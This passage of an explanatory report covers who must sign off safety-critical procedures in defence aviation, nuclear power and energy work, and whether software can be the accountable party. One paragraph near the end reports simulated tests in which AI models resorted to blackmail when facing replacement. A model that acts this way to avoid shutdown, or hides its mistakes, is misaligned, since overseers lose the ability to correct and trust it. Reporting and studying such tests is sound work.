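| Probability over an item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (at least 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
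| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 1,000) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The numbers are the standard's examples, and a programme can adopt others with approval. A 2020 Defense Department instruction, *Engineering of Defense Systems*, kept the earlier ranks for accepting risk: the program manager accepts low and medium risks, the program executive officer serious ones and the acquisition executive high ones. In November 2025 the department announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, so they will presumably take over the authority to accept serious risks.

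Destroying an $80 million aircraft is catastrophic by definition, so the probability alone determines who must accept the risk of an engine run on ice. If the engineers rate a runaway aircraft "occasional", the acquisition executive must decide. If they rate it "remote", the program executive officer can accept the risk. If they rate it "improbable", the program manager can accept it alone, which gives a manager who is behind schedule a reason to prefer that rating.

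Testing could not settle the matter either. Engineers would have to observe about three million lifetimes without a mishap to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of one over an item's life is less than one in a million. They rely on analysis and judgement instead, so an official who accepts the risk needs to know how they made the estimate.

The standard also limits how much a procedure can contribute to the estimate. Engineers should first try to design the hazard out, then reduce it through design changes, then add safety devices, then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and programmes should avoid relying on these alone against catastrophic or critical mishaps. An interlock that held the engines at idle until the chocks were in place would therefore be a better safeguard on ice than a mandatory written instruction, however carefully the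 GFR had reviewed it.

The standard treats software separately because engineers can rarely estimate how often it will fail. They grade it by the severity of the mishap it could contribute to and by how much control it has over the equipment. Software that can act when nobody is able to intervene needs the most rigorous analysis and testing. If the developers leave that work unfinished for software in the most critical grade, the programme must record the software's contribution to the risk as high. The standard has no provision for software to accept a risk.

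### The safety case for Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner, caught fire over Afghanistan a few minutes after refuelling in the air. The crew tried to reach Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded before they could land, killing all 14 people on board. Investigators concluded that fuel had probably escaped into a bay near the right wing root and ignited on a very hot air duct.

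The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the design, prepared it between 2001 and 2005 for the Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft, with QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work was supposed to find hazards such as fuel pipes close to hot ducts. The safety case considered fire in the bay where XV230 later burned, but rated it "improbable".

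The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out how this had happened. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm it.

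Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems presented its work as complete in 2004, although it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified. He also found that its representatives deliberately did not disclose the scale of this at the meetings where the customer was deciding whether to accept the work. The ministry's team, which had given much of the task to a relatively junior person without enough supervision, signed off the work anyway. QinetiQ supported the decision without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

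Boeing's pilots concealed information from the officials who approved the 737 MAX training report. The Nimrod team and its adviser were also misled, but they had the reports, and a careful reader could have found the open hazards in them. The customer seems to have relied on the contractor's expertise, and the adviser did not do the checks it was hired to do. A fourth signatory to the safety case would probably have made little difference if that person had also relied on the other three.

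It is harder to be sure that better reading in 2004 would have saved the aircraft, because someone would also have had to understand the hazard, win the argument over money and get the fleet modified or grounded in time. Haddon-Cave thought this would have happened. But there had been other warnings, including a hot-air duct that ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and the ministry did not recognise what that rupture meant for the rest of the fleet.

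### Duty holders

Haddon-Cave criticised named individuals at the ministry and both companies, but also blamed years of cuts and reorganisations that had left responsibility for airworthiness spread across the ministry. He recommended a powerful independent regulator and clearer personal responsibility. In April 2010 the ministry established the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), whose regulations introduced a chain of named duty holders for aviation.

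A duty holder is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command. There are usually three levels: a station or force commander (the delivery duty holder), a more senior commander (the operating duty holder) and the head of the service (the senior duty holder). Each must make sure that risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing them until any further reduction would take money, time or effort grossly out of proportion to the benefit. A duty holder who cannot achieve this must refer the risk upwards or stop the flying.

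Naming people matters legally in Britain because the main workplace safety statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, allows prosecutors to charge individuals who work for the Crown but not the Crown itself. If the ministry were the only accountable party, a court could not punish it under the Act for an unsafe aircraft.

In the United States, an acquisition official accepts a serious risk, and a representative of the people who will use the aircraft must agree. A British duty holder both accepts the risk and commands the flying that creates it, and can suspend that flying immediately. But duty holders depend on a separate procurement organisation for engineering advice and modifications. A station commander may be able to ground the fleet over a dangerous duct but not to pay for a replacement, much as the mechanic cannot hire more mechanics.

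When a contractor flies British military aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) approves the company as an organisation, and the company must appoint a named accountable manager for its military flying. In the United States, the corresponding approval comes from the Government Flight Representative (GFR), who works for the customer.

Haddon-Cave also proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, proportionate and easy to understand. He said the people operating the aircraft should write them as far as possible, instead of buying them from consultants. A commander might be more likely to read such a document before signing it. Fatal military crashes are too rare to show whether duty holders have made British military flying safer, but having duty holders makes it harder for a commander to claim that somebody else was responsible for the risk.

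## Who must sign in nuclear power and other energy work?

The company that runs a US nuclear plant writes its own procedures and, for the most part, approves them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires the company to follow a controlled approval process and to work out, before many changes, whether it may make them without the NRC's approval. Unlike a Government Flight Representative, who signs a defence contractor's procedures, the NRC does not sign each one. Company employees therefore make most of these decisions, under rules that the NRC has been rewriting throughout 2026.

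### How a plant procedure becomes valid

Suppose engineers at a plant want to revise an emergency procedure. When an alarm sounds, an operator must start a backup cooling pump by hand, and the plant's safety analysis assumes this takes no more than 10 minutes. Trainees in the simulator keep starting the wrong pump, so the engineers' draft adds two checks before that step. With the checks, crews need up to 15 minutes.

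The draft falls under Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the quality assurance rules for nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a package of rule changes proposed in July 2026, the agency's predecessor added Appendix B in 1970, when plants were becoming more complex and near misses had shown the need for formal programmes. Two of its 18 criteria matter most for procedures. Criterion V requires the company to document activities affecting quality in instructions, procedures or drawings, and to follow them. For important tasks, these documents must include acceptance criteria. An instruction to "start the pump", for example, would probably also need to give a flow rate that shows the pump is working.

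Under Criterion VI, authorised personnel must review each document for adequacy and approve its release, and the company must ensure that people use the approved version where they do the work. The organisations that reviewed and approved the original must also review and approve any changes, unless the company designates another organisation. Under Criterion I, the company may delegate quality assurance work to contractors or consultants but remains responsible for it, much as a prime defence contractor is responsible for a procedure that its subcontractor wrote.

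The plant's quality assurance programme and technical specifications, rather than Appendix B, identify the authorised personnel. The technical specifications are the operating limits and administrative rules that form part of the plant's licence. In the NRC's standard version, the plant manager is responsible for overall operation and must delegate that responsibility in writing when absent. The manager or a designee must approve, in advance, every test, experiment or modification to equipment that affects nuclear safety. Older specifications also require a committee of senior plant staff to review procedures before the manager approves them. Many plants have since moved such details into their quality assurance programmes.

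Urgent corrections can follow a shorter approval process. Typically, two members of the plant's management staff, at least one of whom holds a senior operator's licence, may approve a temporary change that does not alter the procedure's intent. The usual reviewers then have 14 days to examine it. Correcting a valve number would qualify, but it would be hard to argue that adding five minutes to an emergency response preserves the procedure's intent.

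### The 50.59 review

The plant manager's approval makes the new procedure valid within the company, but the company may not be legally allowed to adopt it. The Atomic Energy Act requires a licence amendment for significant changes to a plant or its procedures, and the NRC has wide discretion to define "significant", which it does in 10 CFR 50.59. In a 50.59 review, a company decides whether a change needs the NRC's prior approval. Most plants follow NEI 96-07, industry guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2000 and that divides the review into three steps.

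The first step is to check whether section 50.59 applies to the change. A change to the technical specifications always needs an amendment, while security plans, emergency plans and the quality assurance programme have their own change rules. Purely administrative procedures are also excluded. The pump procedure is covered because it is described in the plant's final safety analysis report, in which the company explained to the NRC how the plant works and why it is safe. Section 50.59 expressly covers the operator actions and response times that the report assumes.

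The next step is screening, in which the reviewer asks whether the change would adversely affect something the plant's equipment must do, the way people or machines control it, or an analysis showing that it will work. A five-minute delay would count as adverse even if it came from added safety checks, but fixing a spelling mistake would not. The guidance also treats replacing a manual action with an automatic one, or the reverse, as adverse at this stage, so if the engineers proposed software to start the pump instead, they would still have to complete the third step.

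That step is the evaluation, which has eight questions. If the answer to any of them is yes, the company must get an amendment before making the change.

| Would the change... | The pump procedure |
|---|---|
| 1. make an accident in the safety report more than minimally more frequent? | No, because the operator starts the pump after the accident has begun |
| 2. make a malfunction of important equipment more than minimally more likely? | Probably not, if the checks prevent wrong starts |
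| 3. increase the consequences of such an accident more than minimally? | Depends on the new radiation dose calculation |
| 4. increase the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally? | Depends on the dose if equipment also fails |
| 5. create the possibility of a different type of accident? | No |
| 6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result? | Only if a late start could cause a new kind of failure |
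| 7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material? | Depends on the fuel temperature |
| 8. depart from a method of evaluation in the safety report? | Only if the engineers calculate the effects in a new way |

"Minimal" is vague, so the guidance supplies some numbers. For questions 3 and 4, the dose may rise by no more than a tenth of the gap between the current calculated dose and the regulatory limit:

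allowed increase = 0.1 × (limit − current dose)

Suppose the calculated dose is 15 rem, a unit of radiation dose, and the limit is 25 rem. The allowed increase is 0.1 × (25 − 15), or 1 rem. If the 15-minute start raises the dose to 15.8 rem, the answer to question 3 is no. If it raises the dose to 16.3 rem, the company needs an amendment, even though the dose is still well below the limit. After a change to 15.8 rem, the next change may add only 0.92 rem, so a series of small changes can approach the limit but never reach it. For some accidents, the guidance also sets a lower ceiling.

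Question 7 has no such tolerance. After a loss of coolant, the metal tubes around the fuel must stay at or below 2,200°F. A delay that raised the calculated peak from 2,050°F to 2,120°F would pass, but a rise to 2,210°F would not.

Question 8 is meant to stop an engineer who gets 2,210°F from switching to a newer computer program that gives 2,090°F. According to the NRC, a new method counts as a departure unless the NRC has already approved it for that use. Changing even one element of the existing method also counts, unless the results are conservative or essentially the same. The newer program may well be more accurate, but the company cannot use it to avoid asking the NRC for approval.

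AI tools are now available to draft the answers, but whoever drafts them, the company must keep a written evaluation explaining why it did not need an amendment. It keeps records of procedure changes for five years and of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. The NRC may therefore first hear of a change nearly two years after the company made it. Section 50.59 does not specify who signs the evaluation, but plants usually require a trained preparer and a separate reviewer.

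### A wrong answer at San Onofre?

A company that wrongly concludes it can make a change without NRC approval has broken the rule, even if the change turns out to be harmless. The NRC can cite or fine the company, which may have to reverse the change or apply for the amendment it should have sought.

Southern California Edison installed new steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011, largely under section 50.59. On 31 January 2012 a tube in one of them leaked. Inspectors found wear in more than 3,000 tubes across the two reactors, some of which had been vibrating against each other. The manufacturer's computer program had underestimated how fast the steam would flow. Neither reactor ran again, and the company closed the plant in June 2013.

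The NRC's Inspector General reported in 2014 that the agency's inspectors had missed weaknesses in the company's 50.59 evaluation in 2009. As a result, the NRC could not be sure whether the replacement had needed an amendment. An application for one might have prompted someone to question the program, but reviewers could also have accepted its results, as the manufacturer and the company had. The case suggests that the company's answer to the eight questions can go unexamined, but it is weaker evidence that a different answer would have saved the plant.

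The July proposal would give companies more room to answer the questions themselves. To show that a change passes questions 1 and 2, they could use a probabilistic risk assessment, a model of how equipment failures and human errors might combine to damage the reactor. They could do this only if the NRC had accepted the model in an earlier application, the model fully covered the change, and the company preserved safety margins and backup protections. Engineers could still rely on their own judgement instead. Companies could also change their calculation methods without an amendment if the NRC had approved their programme for checking those methods. The NRC would then review how the company decides whether to trust a computer program, but not necessarily the program that produced 2,090°F.

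Public comment on the proposal ran until 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the Commission aimed to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The eight questions therefore still apply in their old form in early December 2026.

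### Breaking the licence in an emergency

Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear licensee may take reasonable action in an emergency that departs from its licence conditions or technical specifications. The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and there must be no immediately apparent action within the licence that would protect people adequately or equally well. Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the departure beforehand.

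A fire might disable the backup pump and leave the crew able to cool the reactor only by connecting a system that the technical specifications require them to keep separate. The senior operator on shift could approve the connection immediately, without calling the plant manager or the NRC. The company must report the departure from the specifications as soon as practical, and within an hour. A plant manager without a senior operator's licence could not approve the connection.

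This reverses the usual arrangement in defence, where decisions about greater risks go to more senior officials. It makes sense because there may be only minutes to act, and the person in the control room knows the state of the plant. Automatic systems can shut down a reactor without anyone's approval, but section 50.54(y) gives them no power to authorise a departure from the licence.

### What an operator or engineer can lose

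The NRC licenses control-room staff individually under 10 CFR Part 55. An operator may handle the controls, and a senior operator may also direct others who do. Applicants must pass medical and written examinations and an operating test. Their licences cover particular plants and last six years. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Operators also retrain continually, with an operating test each year and a written examination every two years. While a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and a licensed person must be at the controls.

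Operators can lose their licences if they break the licence conditions or if their conduct endangers the plant. The engineer who prepares a 50.59 evaluation usually has no NRC licence, but 10 CFR 50.5 prohibits deliberate misconduct by employees, contractors and suppliers as well as by the company. Deliberate misconduct means intentionally doing something one knows would put the company in violation, or knowingly giving the NRC or the company materially false or incomplete information. An engineer who gets 15.8 rem because of an arithmetic error has not violated the rule, but one who gets 16.3 and hides the result probably has, and could be barred from nuclear work.

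Proving what somebody knew can be difficult. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, down to its inner lining. A few months earlier, the plant's owner had persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection, partly by giving misleading information about the lid's condition. The NRC barred David Geisen, an engineering manager, from the industry for five years, and in 2007 a jury convicted him of concealing information from the agency. In 2009, an NRC licensing board set aside the ban because a majority found that the agency's staff had not proved he knew the statements were false.

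This case illustrates Bovens's problem of many eyes. A criminal court and a licensing board judged the engineer, Geisen, over the same episode and disagreed. The proceedings also took years, and most of the ban had run by the time they ended. Still, both forums could question Geisen about what he had known when he endorsed the company's statements.

The NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions against companies and individuals in 2025, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis. That was two fewer than in 2024.

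Part 55 is also under revision. In September 2026 the NRC proposed more flexible licensing of control-room staff, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026). The NRC's February slides, *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026), had listed a revision of Part 55 under what appears to be the same rulemaking. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* (2026) gives 9 November as the deadline for comments, so the existing licensing rules will very likely remain in force into 2027.

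### Britain lets the site choose its signers

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the British regulator, attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Only a company or other corporate body can hold a licence. Condition 24 requires the licence holder to follow written instructions in all operations that may affect safety, and to have adequate arrangements for preparing, reviewing and amending those instructions. ONR can insist on approving parts of these arrangements, and the licence holder may not then change those parts without ONR's agreement.

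Condition 12 allows only "suitably qualified and experienced persons" to perform duties that could affect safety, and requires the company to appoint "duly authorised persons", where appropriate, to control and supervise operations. The company decides who is competent. Unlike the NRC, ONR does not examine and license each operator, but it can make the company remove a duly authorised person whom ONR considers unfit.

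A British company would grade a change like the pump procedure by its safety significance, under arrangements that it designed itself and that ONR can inspect. The most significant changes may need ONR's agreement. Britain has no national list of eight questions, so each site, whether a power reactor or an old waste store, can adapt its process to its own hazards. This also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the site asked the right questions.

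Condition 24 does not specify who must approve an operating instruction, so a company might try to have a program do it. Condition 12 would be a serious obstacle, because approving a safety instruction is surely a duty that may affect safety, and a program is not a suitably qualified and experienced person. ONR has published joint principles on AI with its US and Canadian counterparts, but these did not change the licence conditions.

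### Who answers for a reactor with no operator on duty?

Until 2026, US rules were written for power reactors with a crew in the control room. 10 CFR Part 53, an optional set of rules for new reactors of any type, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC. It introduced generally licensed reactor operators for plants designed to control accidents without relying on operators. According to PolicyRisk, the rules also allow for smaller crews and remote operation.

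On 1 May 2026, the NRC proposed a second set of rules, Part 57, which would go further for microreactors. These are very small reactors that a factory might build in large numbers for mines, military bases or remote towns. To qualify, a reactor would have to expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation in an accident and contain no more than 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*.

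Part 57 does not appear to be in force. An executive order set 23 November 2026 as the deadline for the final rule. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that on 22 October the NRC issued a different rule and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations since that order. Part 57 was therefore still a proposal on that date. Even if the NRC met the deadline, a new rule normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

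The NRC's proposed *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) divides plants by whether an operator must act to keep radiation doses within the limit.

| | Operator must act | No operator action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator | A general licence covers every qualified operator, without an application |
| Initial examination | The company may run an NRC-approved examination, and the NRC decides on each licence | The company runs an NRC-approved examination |
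| Medical examination | Required | Not required |
| How the NRC learns the names | From each application | From a yearly list sent by the company |

The Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to license anyone who manipulates a reactor's controls. A general licence can meet that requirement without the NRC examining each person, and the NRC could still suspend individuals or prohibit them from operating under it. But the company would train and test its own operators, and the NRC would rely on inspections instead of approving the training programme beforehand. Experienced inspectors may be scarce. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop.

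The Act does not require anyone to be manipulating the controls at a given moment. *Proposed Part 57*, the NRC's summary of the proposal, lists remote and autonomous operation among the proposal's features. One provision sets how often certain fuel must be inventoried at sites with no personnel. The proposal would also let a plant change its output automatically in response to outside signals, which current rules do not allow. The plant would need automatic controls or protection to keep this safe, or a qualified person able to intervene immediately.

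The company would remain answerable for such a reactor. It would hold the operating licence, which would include its staffing plan, so it could not remove people from the plan without a licence amendment. Wilful violations of most of its obligations could lead to criminal penalties. If the reactor's software malfunctioned, the NRC would pursue the company first, regardless of who was monitoring the reactor.

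It is less clear which individual would be accountable. The proposal requires equipment that lets operators assess the plant and shut it down immediately by hand, which implies that somebody would be available to do so. It also keeps the emergency authority in sections 50.54(x) and (y), so a generally licensed operator could approve a departure from the licence in an emergency, even at a plant where the NRC expects operators to have no safety role. The NRC reasons that the provision exists for unforeseeable situations, so it would be wrong to assume that no one will ever need it.

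This reasoning seems sound, but it creates a problem for an unattended reactor. If an emergency called for a departure from the licence, it would have to wait until a licensed person learned what was happening and decided. A remote operator overseeing twenty reactors might know little about any of them. An applicant could address this in its staffing plan, for instance by limiting the number of reactors per operator, but the NRC has not settled the matter. It asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, according to National Law Review.

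Part 57 would also let applicants use an industry-approved quality assurance programme instead of Appendix B. The NRC estimates that Part 57 would save the industry and the agency about $3.76 billion at a 7 percent discount rate. According to the NRC's *Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking* (2026), a summary of a public meeting in May, one participant asked how the agency had worked out that 90 percent of the savings came from quality assurance requirements. If that share is right, it amounts to about $3.4 billion.

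The programme that the applicant chose and the NRC accepted could therefore determine whether "authorised personnel" would still have to approve procedures at a microreactor. The July package also includes another alternative to Appendix B, called Appendix T, for plants that copy a design already built and operating. Appendix T would be less prescriptive, but companies would still have to review and approve documents, and assign quality assurance responsibilities to specific individuals or teams.

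### Grids, refineries and offshore wells

The rule for electricity grids is simpler. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets binding standards for the grid, and one of them, PER-003, requires companies to staff specified real-time operating positions with people who hold a suitable NERC certificate. A trainee may do the work under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who keeps ultimate responsibility for it. Nobody signs for each decision, because the certificate qualifies the operator to make decisions throughout a shift.

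A US workplace safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119(f)(3), requires refineries and chemical plants that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to certify every year that their operating procedures are "current and accurate". The employer chooses who signs, and that person need not be an engineer. Annual certification can catch a procedure that no longer matches the equipment, but a manager could also sign for 800 procedures without opening any of them.

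After the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 workers in April 2010, US regulators began requiring a registered professional engineer to certify that an offshore well's casing and cement design suits the expected conditions. States license these engineers and can revoke their licences, so the signer risks losing a licence as well as a job.

### The missing lines in the Merrimack Valley

Massachusetts exempted public utilities from the usual requirement that a professional engineer seal engineering plans, so plans for gas pipes did not need a seal. Sealing a plan means stamping and signing it to take professional responsibility for it.

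On 13 September 2018, a contractor's crew was replacing an old cast-iron gas main in Lawrence for Columbia Gas of Massachusetts. The system's regulators controlled the neighbourhood's gas supply using pressure readings from sensing lines attached to the old main. When the crew disconnected that main, its pressure fell, and the regulators compensated by sending far too much gas into the neighbourhood. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital.

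The crew had followed a work package that Columbia Gas had prepared and approved, but the package did not mention moving the sensing lines to the new main. The error was in the approved document, whereas at Toulouse the technicians had departed from the established procedure.

The NTSB, which investigates pipeline accidents as well as air crashes, blamed weak engineering management at Columbia Gas, where the department that knew most about the pressure regulators had not reviewed the plan. In November 2018 the NTSB urged Massachusetts to end the exemption and require a professional engineer's seal on utility engineering drawings. The state changed its law on the last day of that year, and the NTSB later made a similar recommendation to 31 states.

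A seal would have given one engineer a strong personal reason to ask what could go wrong. But an engineer who saw only a package that omitted the sensing lines could still have sealed it in good faith. The NTSB seems to have recognised this, since it also told NiSource, Columbia Gas's parent company, to have every relevant department review such plans before an engineer sealed them. The regulator specialists were the most likely to notice the omission, whether or not any of them held a licence.

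Columbia Gas pleaded guilty to a federal pipeline safety crime in 2020 and paid a $53 million fine. Nobody had been required to seal the plan, so no engineer had risked a professional licence by approving it.

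## Why can an algorithm not be the accountable party?

A company has no mind, but it can be convicted of a crime. Columbia Gas, for example, pleaded guilty to one and paid a $53 million fine. If a company can be accountable, it is less obvious why a program cannot be. People who say it cannot may mean that current law does not allow it, that an algorithm lacks something accountability requires, or that lawmakers ought not to allow it. The first claim is the easiest to prove but also the least permanent, because a legislature could change the law.

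### Who counts as a person

US aviation and nuclear rules mostly apply to "persons". The FAA's definition, in 14 CFR 1.1, covers individuals, companies, associations and government bodies, along with trustees and others who represent them. The NRC's longer definition, in 10 CFR 50.2, also includes any "representative, agent, or agency" of the others it lists. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US case law, a computer program is a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent cannot be an agent in the legal sense.

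Legal personhood alone does not qualify an entity to sign. Boeing is a person under the FAA's definition, but it cannot take the practical test for a mechanic certificate. GFR appointments and nuclear operators' licences also come with personal conditions, and the NRC's licensing rules define an operator as a licensed "individual", a narrower word than "person". So even if Congress made programs legal persons, they would still not meet the conditions for most signing roles.

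Some rules put the duty on the company itself, such as the rule that a refinery's procedures must be certified every year. A program could perhaps produce the certificate, but the company would still be the party that certified the procedures.

### A chatbot's promise and a machine's invention

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Another page on the site correctly stated that the airline did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

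In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal concluded that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Sookman, 2024). It called the argument remarkable and held that the chatbot was just part of the website. According to Mondaq's *It was my chatbot not me*, the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and broke it, and Moffatt lost money by relying on the chatbot's answer.

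*Moffatt* was a dispute over money and does not bind other courts. By the same reasoning, though, if the Ohio repair station's software emailed a customer that a jet was ready to fly, the station would probably have to answer for the message as if a clerk had written it. But the jet would not be legally ready until a certificated mechanic signed. A company can therefore be answerable for what its software does even when the software has no authority to do it.

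The other well-known case involved a kind of signing role, that of inventor on a patent application. In July 2019 Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents and named DABUS, a program he had developed, as the sole inventor. The Patent Office refused. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal, and the Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

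The appeal court based its decision on the word "individual", which the Patent Act uses to define an inventor. Congress's general definitions say that "person" includes companies "as well as individuals", so an individual is ordinarily a human being. The court also noted that inventors must swear that they believe themselves to be the original inventor, which Thaler had done on the program's behalf. The judges did not decide whether an AI can form beliefs, but found nothing in the record to show that one can.

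*Thaler* interprets only the Patent Act. Its reasoning would probably apply to the NRC's rule that an operator is an "individual", but it has less bearing on rules about "persons", a term that also covers companies. The court left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help, which is the patent counterpart of AI-assisted approval. Neither case settles whether a mechanic or a GFR may rely on a program's check before signing.

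### New laws in Tennessee and a bill in Argentina

Several US states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood rather than wait for the courts to decide. Tennessee's statutes have excluded AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of a "person" since April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). Idaho, Utah and North Dakota already had such laws, as SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reported. An Ohio bill would deny AI legal personhood and bar it from acting as a spouse, manager or property owner, according to *Most states are regulating AI despite President Trump's opposition*. A similar one in Oklahoma apparently failed, but HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that the bill's sponsor, Cody Maynard, may try again.

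Maynard told SAN that he wanted to stop companies from shifting the blame for accidents onto AI. In Kentucky, Representative Adrielle Camuel has requested a bill for 2027 to stop criminals from shifting blame onto AI, according to LEX 18's *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

These laws have little effect on most sign-offs in aviation, defence and nuclear power, because federal rules and contracts govern those sign-offs. The Watts Bar nuclear plant is in Tennessee, for example, but the NRC decides who may operate its reactors. State law matters more for professional engineers, whom the states license. If Tennessee requires an engineer to seal a gas company's plans, nobody can now argue that a program is the "person" who sealed them.

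The European Union considered giving robots legal personality but abandoned the idea. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating for any damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the next year. By October 2020 the Parliament had declared that AI systems have no legal personality. In 2024 the EU instead extended its product liability rules to software, so people can claim compensation from the manufacturer for harm caused by a defective program.

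Argentina has gone further than any other country towards companies without people. In June 2026 its president, Javier Milei, promised to create a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would own and operate, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Accounts of the bill conflict. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reported that such a company would need a human administrator, and Stanciuc's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) added that it would need a human promoter with unlimited liability. But according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026), the original text required no responsible human, and the government's Senate supporters agreed to add one only in August.

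The bill was still in the Senate in October. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* explained that even in the bill's original form, the legal person would have been the company, not the program. The August change may leave a loophole, because it would let either a natural or a legal person take responsibility, and a legal person can be another company. Depending on the final wording, someone with a claim against an automated company might find that only another company is responsible for it.

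### Could a program answer, pay and be deterred?

If a legislature made a procedure-checking program a legal person and let it approve the four-engine run, the program would have to answer questions and face consequences to be accountable under Bovens's definition.

A current language model can explain why it approved a procedure, cite the brake data and respond to objections, so the case against machine accountability can no longer rest on an inability to answer questions. In one respect the model might even be a better witness than a person, because investigators could rerun its decision, which they could not do with the workers at Renton. They could restore the same version, give it the same draft and see whether it approved the draft again. They could then add ice to the description of the ramp and see whether the answer changed.

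The reasons a model gives for its output may not be what produced it. People also invent reasons afterwards, but a forum can punish an engineer who knowingly gives a false one. It is unclear what "knowingly" would mean for a program. Pablo Serdán, an Argentine lawyer quoted in Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*, similarly said that malice and negligence are hard to establish in algorithms, which have no will.

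Whether a program can own assets is mostly a matter of legislation. No program owns anything today, but a statute could let one hold a bank account and an insurance policy and use them to pay for a damaged hangar door. Someone else would have to provide the money, though, and how carefully the program worked would depend largely on what that person stood to lose.

The FAA could also give a program a certificate and later revoke it. This might protect the public better than revoking a mechanic's certificate, because it could remove every copy of a faulty model from every repair station at once. But it would be a weaker punishment. A mechanic who loses a certificate loses a livelihood and cannot reapply as a different person. A developer could retrain the model slightly and apply again, and the FAA would have to decide whether this was the same actor. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre,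 2026) makes the related argument that even a conscious AI would not have the right kind of consciousness for personhood, and that the "swarm-like nature" of the most advanced systems makes matters worse.

Deterring an algorithm is harder still. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan partly because prison, the ultimate deterrent for an executive, means nothing to a machine. Milei replied that authorities could fine a non-human corporation, disable it, decertify it, seize its assets or dissolve it. Authorities could do so, but these penalties deter only if the prospect of them changes what the actor does beforehand. The prospect of a penalty can make a GFR read a draft more closely, but an ordinary checking program will process the draft the same way whether the penalty for a mistake is $200,000 or nothing.

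Threats can affect what a language model does. In simulated tests published in June 2025 by Anthropic, an AI developer, models from several companies resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement. This is unlikely to reassure a safety regulator, since a model that acts to avoid shutdown might also hide its mistakes. Developers can train a model to check procedures more carefully without threatening it. That may well work better than a fine, but it is a way to control the model and does not settle who is accountable when the model gets something wrong.

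### The responsibility gap

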